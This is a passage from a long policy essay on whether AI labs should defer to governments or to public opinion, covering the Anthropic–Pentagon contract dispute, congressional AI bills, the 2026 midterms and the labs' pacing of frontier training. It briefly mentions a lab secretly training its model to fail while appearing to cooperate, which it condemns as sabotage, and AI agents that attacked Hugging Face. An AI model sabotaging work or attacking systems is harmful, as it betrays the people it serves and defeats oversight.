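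That objection is strong if the supplier can intervene during an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the exclusions. If so, Anthropic was offering flexibility, but commanders would have had to wait for an executive's answer. A fixed rule, which the Pentagon could accept or reject before signing, would have avoided this.

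Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. According to media reports, the company raised the matter with Palantir, a contractor, after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and nobody disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection to that use. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

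The democratic argument is weaker against terms that a company states in advance. Elected officials are entitled to decide military policy, but it doesn't follow that they can decide who must help carry it out. The United States has had no draft since 1973, so when a president and Congress choose to fight a war, a 20-year-old who thinks it is a mistake can decline to enlist without overriding anybody's vote.

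### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for classified work. Altman said the agreement included the company's prohibition on domestic mass surveillance and its principle that humans must be responsible for the use of force, including by autonomous weapons. He said the Pentagon agreed with both, and he asked it to offer the same terms to every lab.

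On paper, OpenAI wanted much the same protections as Anthropic. The main difference was that OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" as the general standard and relied heavily on existing law and Pentagon policy to define the limits. It also kept control of its own technical safeguards. In a memo to staff that later leaked, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater".

After several days of criticism, Altman admitted that the announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and the two sides added more explicit wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans. He defended the general approach on democratic grounds, writing that government should make the key decisions about society, while companies should have a voice and offer their expertise. But he also said he would rather go to jail than obey an order he believed was unconstitutional.

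Altman and Amodei would both sometimes refuse the government on grounds of conscience. Altman would refuse when the government breaks the constitution, while Amodei would also refuse some things that the constitution and the law allow. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* interprets OpenAI's later commitment to democratic decisions about AI as partly a jab at Anthropic and partly an answer to criticism of the Pentagon deal.

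Altman's position defers more to elected government, but it is weaker where no law addresses a practice. If Congress has never considered whether the military may use AI to combine purchased location records on millions of people, the practice may be lawful only because nobody has voted on it. A lab that allows every lawful use is then deferring to officials, and perhaps not to any decision by voters' representatives.

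OpenAI's technical safeguards would not reassure the appeals court either. A safety layer the company controls could also stop a model at a bad moment, and OpenAI's good intentions would not matter under Katsas's reasoning.

### The government as lawmaker and as customer

Most of the confusion in the dispute comes from treating the government's roles as lawmaker and customer as one. As a lawmaker, it makes rules that bind everyone, and on Christiano's theory a company that disobeys them claims more say than other citizens have. As a customer, it chooses what to buy with public money. It can refuse a seller's terms, negotiate or go elsewhere, but its wishes don't bind the seller.

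The Pentagon demanded "all lawful uses" as a customer, first in its contract talks with Anthropic and then, through Hegseth's January memo, in every AI contract. No act of Congress required AI companies to accept this demand, so Anthropic did not override any law by refusing. Anthropic also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth's response went beyond what a customer can do. A customer can cancel an order, but it can't normally forbid thousands of other companies to deal with the seller, even on matters unrelated to its own business. American courts similarly give the government more freedom to act against the speech of its employees and contractors than against that of other citizens. The government asked for that extra freedom, but Lin said it had used "sovereign power, not contractual power". She also held that the statute gave Hegseth no authority for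 the wider boycott.

The appeals court considered the narrower exclusion from the military's supply chain, which is closer to a purchasing decision. Katsas described the exclusion as a "clean break" that spared the Pentagon from examining every contractor's use of Claude. But the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude without officially labelling its maker a security risk. Anthropic said more than 100 business customers contacted it with fears and doubts after the measures against it.

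If Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act instead, he would have invoked a law, and Anthropic's refusal would have become conscientious refusal in Rawls's sense. The company would have needed a much stronger justification, such as a violation of basic rights. A general belief that it understood AI better than the Pentagon would not have been enough. Anthropic thought the export-control order was mistaken, but it complied in June with that order, which the government had issued as lawmaker.

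Government buying is one way of carrying out democratic decisions, since Congress votes money for defence and the elected president decides how to use it. A supplier who refuses to sell makes this harder. But voters are entitled only to a government that tries to buy what they want, not to a particular company's labour, at least while other companies will sell.

### When a supplier is hard to replace

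Other companies were willing in this case, as Hegseth said and OpenAI confirmed within hours. The Pentagon still gave itself six months to remove Claude, so even a replaceable supplier may be difficult to do without at short notice.

A lab could one day have a model that nobody else can match. If nobody else could find the flaws in a new missile defence system, the lab's refusal to help would leave the country without that protection. The lab would still be declining to take part, but its refusal would work as a veto. The same would be true if the few frontier labs all refused the same use.

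The lab's reasons for refusing don't disappear when it becomes indispensable. Tesch would not have had a duty to sell the gas if he had been its only supplier. But an indispensable lab's refusal does more harm to everyone else, so the lab needs better reasons and has more duties towards the people who depend on it. The rules for doctors are similar. In many countries, a doctor who objects to abortion can decline to perform one but must still help a woman whose life is in danger. An indispensable lab that refuses should at least give long notice, keep supplying the uses it doesn't object to, and help the government develop an alternative.

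The public also has a better case for compelling a lab when no alternative exists. The compulsion should then come from a statute that Congress has debated and that specifies what the lab must supply and what the military may not do with it.

Critics can ask what a lab achieves by refusing if it is easy to replace, since the Pentagon got its AI anyway. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a similar case in 1973, in which an unemployed chemist with a family to support is offered work on chemical weapons. If he turns the job down, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Williams thought that judging the choice only by its consequences ignores each person's special responsibility for what he himself does. A lab can make the same argument for refusing, but it should not then claim that its refusal protected anyone.

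Anthropic argues in Claude's constitution that seizing power illegitimately has usually required the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and citizens, who could refuse, and that AI could remove this check by doing their work. A government that wanted to watch all its critics once needed thousands of willing analysts. If it needs only a few willing labs, each lab's ability to refuse matters more. Hegseth had announced no plan for such surveillance, but a contract allowing all lawful uses would also apply under his successors and whatever laws were then in force.

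### Conscience and commercial interest

Even a lab with good reasons for refusing may not be a good judge of them. Karpf grants that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes. But he thinks Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Karpf also argues that each of Amodei's proposals for pacing AI would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise any that got in its way.

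Karpf's argument was about industry self-regulation, and it fits the Pentagon dispute less well. Anthropic put its $200 million agreement at risk and estimated that the measures, if they stood, could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A company that cared only about money would probably have accepted the clause, especially since it could not see whether the military observed the exclusions.

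The refusal may also have benefited Anthropic, because a reputation for principle can attract customers and employees. The government pointed to reports that the company's revenue grew in the spring, but Lin gave them little weight because she had suspended the measures by then. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the refusal was conscience and how much was a bet on reputation, and the people who made the decision may not know either.

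Commercial interest could also influence where a company draws its lines. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions during the negotiations and kept two. Those two may have been the only ones that mattered, or the ones it could keep without losing too much business. It allowed offensive cyber operations, which can also kill people if they shut down a hospital.

Another objection applies even to a company with perfect motives. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, shares Just Security's alarm that Anthropic alone decided whether to release Mythos, though she concedes it may have decided well. "Benevolent dictatorship is still dictatorship," she writes. She doubts companies can fix this by creating their own overseers. Facebook funded an independent Oversight Board with more than $200 million, but in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg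 rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting it.

Stanger's objection is strong against a company that governs other people, as Facebook does when it decides what billions of users may say, but weaker against a company that refuses a contract. Amodei's conscience determined only what Anthropic would help the Pentagon do, not what the Pentagon could do. Deferring to the government also raises a problem of motives, because officials have interests too. Lin found that the officials in this case wanted to make an example of a critic.

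Anthropic's supporters in court included retired senior military officers, Catholic theologians and employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google, all of whom had little to gain from its success. Their support makes it harder to dismiss the two exclusions as one executive's eccentricity or a sales tactic, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic was right.

### How a lab should refuse

The objections suggest some limits, including that a lab should publish its reasons so that people who don't trust its motives can judge the argument instead. Amodei did this, although Michael complained that Anthropic was using the negotiations for public relations. Publicity does put pressure on officials, but a private refusal would have left Congress and voters unaware that the military wanted to remove limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

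The refusal should also be narrow, and the customer should know about it before signing. Anthropic's two exclusions meet these conditions better than a ban on all military work would, and much better than its reported offer to consider exceptions by phone. A lab must never pretend to cooperate while training its model to fail. Doing so would be the sabotage Congress wrote the supply-chain laws to prevent, and would justify the distrust Michael expressed.

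The lab should then accept the lawful consequences. Rawls thought that people who commit civil disobedience show their fidelity to law partly by being willing to accept the penalty. A company that declines a sale normally loses the customer, and Anthropic doesn't object to that. But a lab doesn't have to accept unlawful consequences, and Anthropic was right to challenge the designations in court. If it finally loses, it should comply with the exclusion, but it would not have to sign the clause.

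A lab that refuses because the law is out of date should say what law would satisfy it. Anthropic can test Claude's reliability itself, so it can decide when Claude is ready for use in a weapon, but only Congress can decide how much the government may learn about Americans by combining their data. If Congress debated the subject and authorised a particular kind of surveillance, with warrants and independent oversight, Anthropic could still decline to supply it, but could no longer give the lack of a suitable law as its reason.

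## Whether governments carry out what the public wants on AI

A lab that waits for Congress to fill a gap in the law assumes that Congress will eventually do roughly what voters want. If it does, it makes little difference whether labs follow elected government or public opinion. The two would conflict only while the law was catching up with a change in opinion, and a lab could wait until it did.

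If policy does not follow settled public opinion, the disagreement between the public and the government is lasting, and a lab has less reason to defer to the government. Christiano argues that people should obey a statute because everyone had an equal say in it, which is harder to believe if most people's views make no difference to what passes. A lab would still have other reasons to defer, since voters could remove officials, and a government that ignored the polls might still know more than the lab about foreign spies.

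### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have long disagreed about whether officials should follow public opinion. A delegate does what the voters want, while a trustee decides for them what is best. Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of the trustee in 1774, in a speech to the voters of Bristol, who had just elected him to the British Parliament. "Your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment," he told them. He later supported freer trade with Ireland, which many Bristol merchants opposed, and by 1780 he was so unpopular in the city that he gave up his bid to keep the seat.

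Hanna Pitkin thought each side was partly right. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), she argued that someone does not represent people if they regularly do the opposite of what those people want, or if they merely carry messages without exercising any judgement. In her view, representatives act in their constituents' interests and stay responsive to them. They may go against their constituents' wishes, though not persistently, and they owe an explanation when they do.

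A gap between polls and policy is a failure only if officials are supposed to be delegates, who do what the public wants, rather than trustees, who use their own judgment about what is good for the public. When most adults say AI is developing too quickly and the president refuses to slow it down, he has failed as a delegate. He may still have done his job as a trustee if he honestly believes that losing the lead to China would hurt Americans more than a fast pace will. Critics would then have to show that he is wrong about China, which they can't do with a poll.

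But a trustee must judge for the voters' benefit. A president who kept AI development fast because AI investors paid for his party's campaigns would fail as a trustee. So even if Burke's defenders don't mind how often policy departs from public opinion, they need to know why it does.

### Whose opinions American policy follows

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) is the best-known attempt to measure whether the US government does what the public wants. It used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking Americans whether they favoured a particular policy change. From the answers, Gilens and Page estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and at the 90th percentile. They also counted the powerful interest groups on each side, then checked whether the government had made the change within four years.

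Gilens and Page found that average citizens' opinions predicted policy when considered alone, but barely predicted it after controlling for the views of the affluent and of interest groups. With those held constant, the chance of a policy change was about 30% whether few or most average citizens wanted it. The chance rose from 18% to 45% when support among the affluent rose from one in five to four in five. Interest groups also had a large effect. Business groups had more influence than mass-membership groups, mainly because more of them were active on each issue.

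Average citizens still often got what they wanted, because affluent people usually wanted the same thing. Gilens and Page call this "democracy by coincidence".

In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien checked how often the affluent and the middle disagreed on the same 1,779 questions. Majorities of both groups took the same side on 1,594 of them, about 90%. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 98 times (53%) and the middle 87 times (47%), a difference that could easily be chance. A change that only the affluent favoured passed 37% of the time, compared with 26% for one that only the middle favoured. Branham and his co-authors conclude that the rich have too much influence, but "just not by much".

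This is good evidence against the view that the rich nearly always beat the middle class. But most proposals fail, so whoever opposes a change usually wins without doing anything. In 67 of the middle class's 87 wins, the affluent wanted a change that didn't happen. *Do the Affluent Override Average Americans?* (2020) compared 22 ways of defining disagreement and found that win rates are an unreliable measure of influence.

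The reply also does not refute the finding that matters most for AI, which is that even when 80% of the public wanted a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time. For narrow majorities, the figure was about 30%. Majorities that oppose a change usually get their way, partly because the American system divides power between two chambers of Congress, a president and the states. People who want slower AI development are asking for a change, because labs can continue at their current pace without a new law.

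A popular AI bill could still pass despite these findings. The surveys ended two decades before ChatGPT, and the statistical model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, which leaves much to depend on the particular issue.

### The fight over state laws

Congress has taken one clear vote on AI regulation. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from Trump's tax bill. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) describes the moratorium as the top priority for large technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta. Sacks, then a White House adviser, had also supported it. Its opponents included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. Senators had tried to save the measure by cutting it to five years and exempting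 some laws, but the deal collapsed during an all-night session.

The moratorium would have been a policy change, and its opponents only had to block it, so the companies' defeat does not necessarily contradict Gilens and Page's finding that business groups are powerful.

The vote also fits the polls. In surveys the following year, clear majorities said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and banning state rules without passing federal ones would have meant even less regulation. But those surveys didn't cover whether the states or Congress should regulate AI, and someone who wants strict rules might still prefer one national law to fifty state laws.

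Five months later Trump attempted by executive order part of what the Senate had refused to enact. He told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws he considered burdensome. California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

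Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) objected to headlines announcing that Trump had blocked state AI laws, because canceling a state's law takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, not a president's order. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that six months later, states were increasingly regulating AI despite the order.

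A lab that wants to follow "the government" has to choose which part of it to follow, because the president, the Senate and the California legislature are all elected and they disagreed. The legal position is fairly simple, since Trump's order instructs federal agencies and does not release any lab from California's disclosure law. The Senate and the states that passed laws were also closer to public opinion than the president was. A lab that takes both law and opinion seriously therefore has two reasons to comply with state laws, and neither is a reason to help the Justice Department challenge them.

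### The bills in Congress

For most of 2026, Congress behaved much as Gilens and Page would have predicted. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. One would have required outside audits and incident reports from developers of advanced AI. In the Senate, John Kennedy was about to introduce a bill for an AI "kill switch", Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that senators expected none of these proposals to advance.

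By early December, members had put forward three stronger proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in how much they require:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies on independent organisations to check the models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
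- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent organisations, but a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Regulators could also limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities.

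None of the three would override stronger state laws, unlike the moratorium proposed in 2025. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

Any of these proposals would partly satisfy the majority who want more regulation. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% wanted the United States to establish safety guardrails for AI. But almost anyone can support "guardrails", so that figure doesn't help a legislator choose between a disclosure rule and a licence. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that deals directly with pace, which most people complained about in the AP-NORC poll, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

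All three proposals would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. He might sign some of them. The White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, and Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's current approach into law. Federal policy has therefore moved noticeably towards what polls show the public wants on oversight, but it has barely moved on slowing AI down.

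### What voters decided in November 2026

The 2026 midterm elections gave the public a chance to change who makes these decisions, and Democrats won both the House and the Senate (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Sources disagree about how much AI affected the result. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win, but exit polls from CBS News (2026) point to economic issues.

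Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, found that AI drove the vote of 1% of people, the lowest figure for any issue on its list. When the firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, people put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, reported both results at a webinar described in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

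These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A voter who blames a data centre for a higher electricity bill may tell a pollster that the cost of living decided her vote. Still, a new Congress elected mostly because of concern about prices has no clear instructions from voters about frontier models.

The local ballot measures are better evidence, because each concerned a single issue. Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted development or expressed opposition to it, and rejected 13 that would have supported it. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor at the same webinar, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas.

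Those results are more lopsided than Annenberg's summer survey, in which 61% opposed a data centre in their own area. People were probably already angry about data centres in the places that put them on the ballot. The votes are also weak evidence of what people think about frontier models, since someone can dislike a noisy building and have no view on what a company trains inside it. But voters deciding directly were far more united than the councils of Memphis and Cheyenne had been on similar questions.

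Politicians may respond to opinion even when an issue decides few votes. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, noted that Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania both grew more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Abbott lost despite this shift. Mamo was guessing at the reason for it, since he had not seen the governors' internal polls.

### The AI companies' political money

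People who own, run or invest in frontier labs tried to influence the same elections. They spent mostly through super PACs, American committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

The larger network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its biggest donors.

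Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave $1 million of his own money. Anthropic gave millions more to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that the money not go to elections. That condition may matter less than it seems, because a gift that pays for a group's other work can free its other donors' money for campaigns.

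AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats. More than a quarter of it went to a single Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, was running for the House. Leading the Future spent over $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so it is unclear what Leading the Future gained from its spending.

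After that, both networks became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats, which makes sense if a donor wants goodwill from people who are sure to be in Congress. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline." Stan reports that Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

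### Can a lab follow a government it has paid to influence?

If Congress passed the light national rules that Leading the Future wants, and OpenAI said it would follow the decision of the people's representatives, critics could answer that OpenAI was partly following its own president and investors. A drug company has the same problem when it cites a study it paid for as independent, even if the study is sound. Anthropic would have this problem too if Congress passed the law Amodei proposed.

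Defenders reply that lobbying is an ordinary part of democracy. Unions, churches and environmental groups all pay to influence elections, and the First Amendment protects their right to do so. Legislators need information that only the labs have. The two networks opposed each other, so neither could simply buy the result. Brockman's donations were also his own, not OpenAI's.

The defenders are right about what labs and their executives may do, and right that the resulting law would bind everyone, including the people who lobbied for it. A union that campaigned for a minimum wage, for example, has to pay it to its own cleaners. But the critics' point was about evidence. The more a lab has spent on influencing a law, the less it can learn from that law about what society has decided.

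This kind of participation may be ordinary, but it is very unequal, and the two networks' efforts don't cancel out on every question. They disagree about how strictly to regulate frontier AI, but voters who want labs to stop building it seem to have had no backer of similar size.

How far a lab can rely on a government's position depends on what the lab asked for. A lab that fought a restriction and lost can be fairly sure that the restriction wasn't its own idea, and has good reason to take it seriously. But if a lab or its investors campaigned against regulation and Congress did nothing, the lab can't treat the lack of a law as the public's permission. Gilens and Page point out that they cannot tell from their data which proposals officials rejected and which they refused to consider, and a lab that infers consent from the absence of a law has the same difficulty.

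### Whom people want in charge

People distrust both politicians and companies on AI, so it matters whom they would prefer. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) surveyed 2,000 American adults in spring 2025. Asked how important it is to have a responsible body oversee the most capable AI systems, nearly half answered 10 out of 10, and 78% answered at least 6.

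When asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI, people most often chose "none of the above". Among those who chose an arrangement, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business. The American government and private firms each got moderate support on their own.

This is surprising, because 72% of the same people rated the importance of American leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10, and 72% also rated their concern about Chinese leadership at least 6. People more worried about China were somewhat more likely to choose the American government or private firms. People who cared more about oversight leaned towards a multinational partnership.

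Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion. It could equally mean distrust of every option on the list, which would be a bigger problem for anyone designing a new institution. The question also combined operating a model with regulating it, so respondents couldn't choose to have a company operate it and a government regulate it, as with airlines.

Even so, the survey gives little support to either side of the argument about deference. Few people want labs to govern themselves, and 74% of respondents in the Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek cites said they didn't trust the leaders of AI companies. But people who want a partnership are not asking labs to do whatever the White House says. A lab cannot create a multinational regulator, though it could publicly support one and share its test results with several governments in the meantime.

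### What would settle the question

It is too early to say whether American policy on AI follows public opinion. Gilens and Page allowed four years for each proposal to pass, and most of those that passed did so within two. By that standard, Congress has until about 2030 to act on what majorities wanted in 2026. Labs may train several generations of models before then, so people who want labs to follow public opinion directly are unwilling to wait.

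One failed bill would prove little, since even changes with 80% support fail more than half the time. A better test would follow many AI proposals for several years, using polls that describe what each bill would do and its drawbacks. The most useful proposals would be ones on which the public disagrees with the companies and their investors, because when they agree, the outcome can't show whether the public had any influence. Limits on the growth of capabilities might be one such proposal, if voters still supported them after hearing that American models could fall behind Chinese ones.

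If officials should act as trustees, their reasons matter as much as the results. If the House debated the SAFE AI Act and voted it down because most members thought it would help China, Burke could defend them, and voters could judge the argument at the next election. But if the bill had wide support and died in committee without a vote, while its opponents collected money from AI investors, that outcome would be hard to defend on either view.

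## Whether holding back needs less authority than going ahead

A lab that wants to slow down does not have to wait for the SAFE AI Act, because no American law requires anyone to train a stronger model by a certain date. Trump wants the labs to move fast, but he has only given them permission to build, which they do not have to use.

If a lab goes ahead, its next model will expose people to risk whether or not they use it, so they can demand a justification. Nobody seems to have a comparable complaint against a lab that waits. If that is right, a lab can hold back because a poll shows that most American adults think AI is developing too quickly. The poll has no authority, but the lab doesn't need anyone's orders to stop.

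This asymmetry has a legal limit, because governments can sometimes compel a company to produce something, as Hegseth threatened to do with the Defense Production Act. But when the heads of several labs talked about slowing down in the autumn of 2026, the president only disagreed with them, so a lab could have slowed down because the public wanted it to without defying a government order.

### The call to slow down and the replies

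On September 12 Amodei proposed a three-step plan. Each frontier lab would admit embedded evaluators, who could check whether it was keeping its promises. Labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance. He did not want labs to stop training models.

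Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, who don't slow anything down by themselves. The slowdown came in the second step, which depended on the other labs and the government.

Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would match the commitment, and Musk agreed too, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) also lists Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. They gave up little by agreeing, since the plan did not require anyone to slow down alone. Trent thinks "frontier" is a word that "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat", and Karpf is suspicious for similar reasons. Lab employees had raised the idea earlier. In a July letter, 1,134 of them urged the government to develop ways of controlling how fast AI advances.

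Trump replied by citing China ("whoever wins with AI wins"). He also allowed that guardrails were possible but disputed the facts, saying that "negative forces" were bringing up "things that won't happen".

According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks told the labs to slow down if they needed to but to ask for nothing in return. In a Bloomberg interview, relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), he called product safety a basic obligation and complained that the labs seemed to be using it to bargain for relief from antitrust law or liability. He preferred product liability to a system of government approvals, but was open to transparency and audit standards if the auditors had no cosy ties to AI companies. He also told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech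 is safe*, 2026), and doubted that the danger was as great as the labs claimed.

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and it created no binding rules, so a lab could have sped up or slowed down the next day without breaking any law.

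### Anthropic's six weeks

On November 30 Anthropic announced that it too was holding back. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. The delay ran from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend.

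As an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it to help build better ones, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). No incident had prompted the delay, and Amodei said the company would extend it if necessary. Anthropic had also paused some model launches. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, thought people were overlooking other costly steps, such as moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

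Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026) disagrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. His group, the AI Futures Project, models the pace of AI progress and estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The main reason seems to be that Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the training run that starts in January can use better methods than one started in November.

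Lifland expects more from the 14-day wait. If developers kept it up while AI took over AI research, he thinks it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. In his essay, Amodei recommended that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland's group thinks this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

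The AI Futures Project wants a much longer pause than Amodei does, and it calls its figures for the longer wait highly uncertain. It also thinks two to three days is a slight underestimate. But the estimate is plausible, and it suggests that a lab can make a real sacrifice without slowing AI down very much. A count of days also leaves out some of the benefit, because if Anthropic makes its weights harder to steal, that protection will still be there in the spring.

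### Safety or public opinion?

Amodei's reasons for slowing down were about safety. In September, his reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown how a more capable swarm might cause a catastrophe. In November, he cited security and alignment. OpenAI's chief scientist had also cited safety, saying that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed. Amodei also wrote that society must have a say, and that slowing down would leave more time for public deliberation, but he presented this as an extra benefit.

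The labs were therefore moving in the direction most people wanted, but without deferring to them. This will matter if Anthropic finishes its security work in January and most Americans still think AI is moving too fast. Anthropic will then have no reason of its own to keep waiting, but the public's reasons will remain. Many of the people AP-NORC polled wanted protection for workers, and securing a model's weights doesn't protect people whose jobs the model can do.

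A lab that slowed down out of deference would have to say so and explain what change in opinion would let it speed up again. Amodei sets no such condition for Anthropic's delay in either of his two essays.

### People who would have benefited

Delay also harms people. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Roughly 170,000 people die every day worldwide, most of them from disease. If Amodei is right, delaying these cures by even three days could lead to hundreds of thousands of deaths. The true figure would probably be lower, because new drugs also have to be tested and manufactured, but still substantial.

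The usual reply is that failing to help people is different from harming them. A drug company that drops a promising project disappoints patients, but it doesn't wrong them as it would by selling them poison. By the same reasoning, a lab that causes a disaster by releasing a model has harmed its victims, while a lab that waits has made patients no worse off.

Consequentialists, who judge an act only by its results, reject that distinction. They might still favour caution because a lab can release a model later but can't undo a pandemic. That argument works for humanity as a whole, but not for someone who will die before a delayed model could help them.

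So patients are entitled to a good reason for the delay, even though they have no right to the next model. The lab could also delay selectively, holding off on training a stronger general model while giving medical researchers more access to its existing ones.

Taking a model away is harder to justify than not releasing it, because people may already depend on it. When Anthropic switched off two models in June, it left some defenders of computer networks worse off than they were the week before.

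### A rival takes the lead

Anthropic has argued that if one lab paused while its competitors continued, the pause would change which lab leads without creating the public deliberation that is missing. It has also warned that everyone could be less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes both points and mentions a 2023 open letter that called on every lab to pause large training runs for six months. The letter received tens of thousands of signatures, but no lab paused.

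This objection is mostly about whether restraint works. A lab is entitled to slow down even if doing so achieves little, but if it slows down for the public's sake, it should care whether the public gets what it wanted. The majority in the polls complained about the speed of AI development in general, not Anthropic's in particular, and would gain nothing if another company trained the same model a month later.

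The danger depends on the length of the delay. Amodei estimates that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If the lead is six months, a six-week halt would use up nearly a quarter of it. But Anthropic didn't halt its research, and if Lifland's estimate is right, it lost only a few days. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also thinks the United States has other ways to hold China back and has room for reasonable precautions.

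Lifland would not rely on the American lead at all. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the lead could last, so the United States would need a deal with China.

Labs should be wary of this objection because it is convenient for them. As Felstead points out, each lab may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. Amodei argues that Anthropic can raise the industry's standards more easily as a leading lab. Mowshowitz replies that racing to stay in the lead also makes other labs race.

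### When the labs agree among themselves

The obvious solution is for the labs to slow down together, but then the dominant firms would be deciding the pace of AI for everybody. When only one lab delays, its customers can switch to another company.

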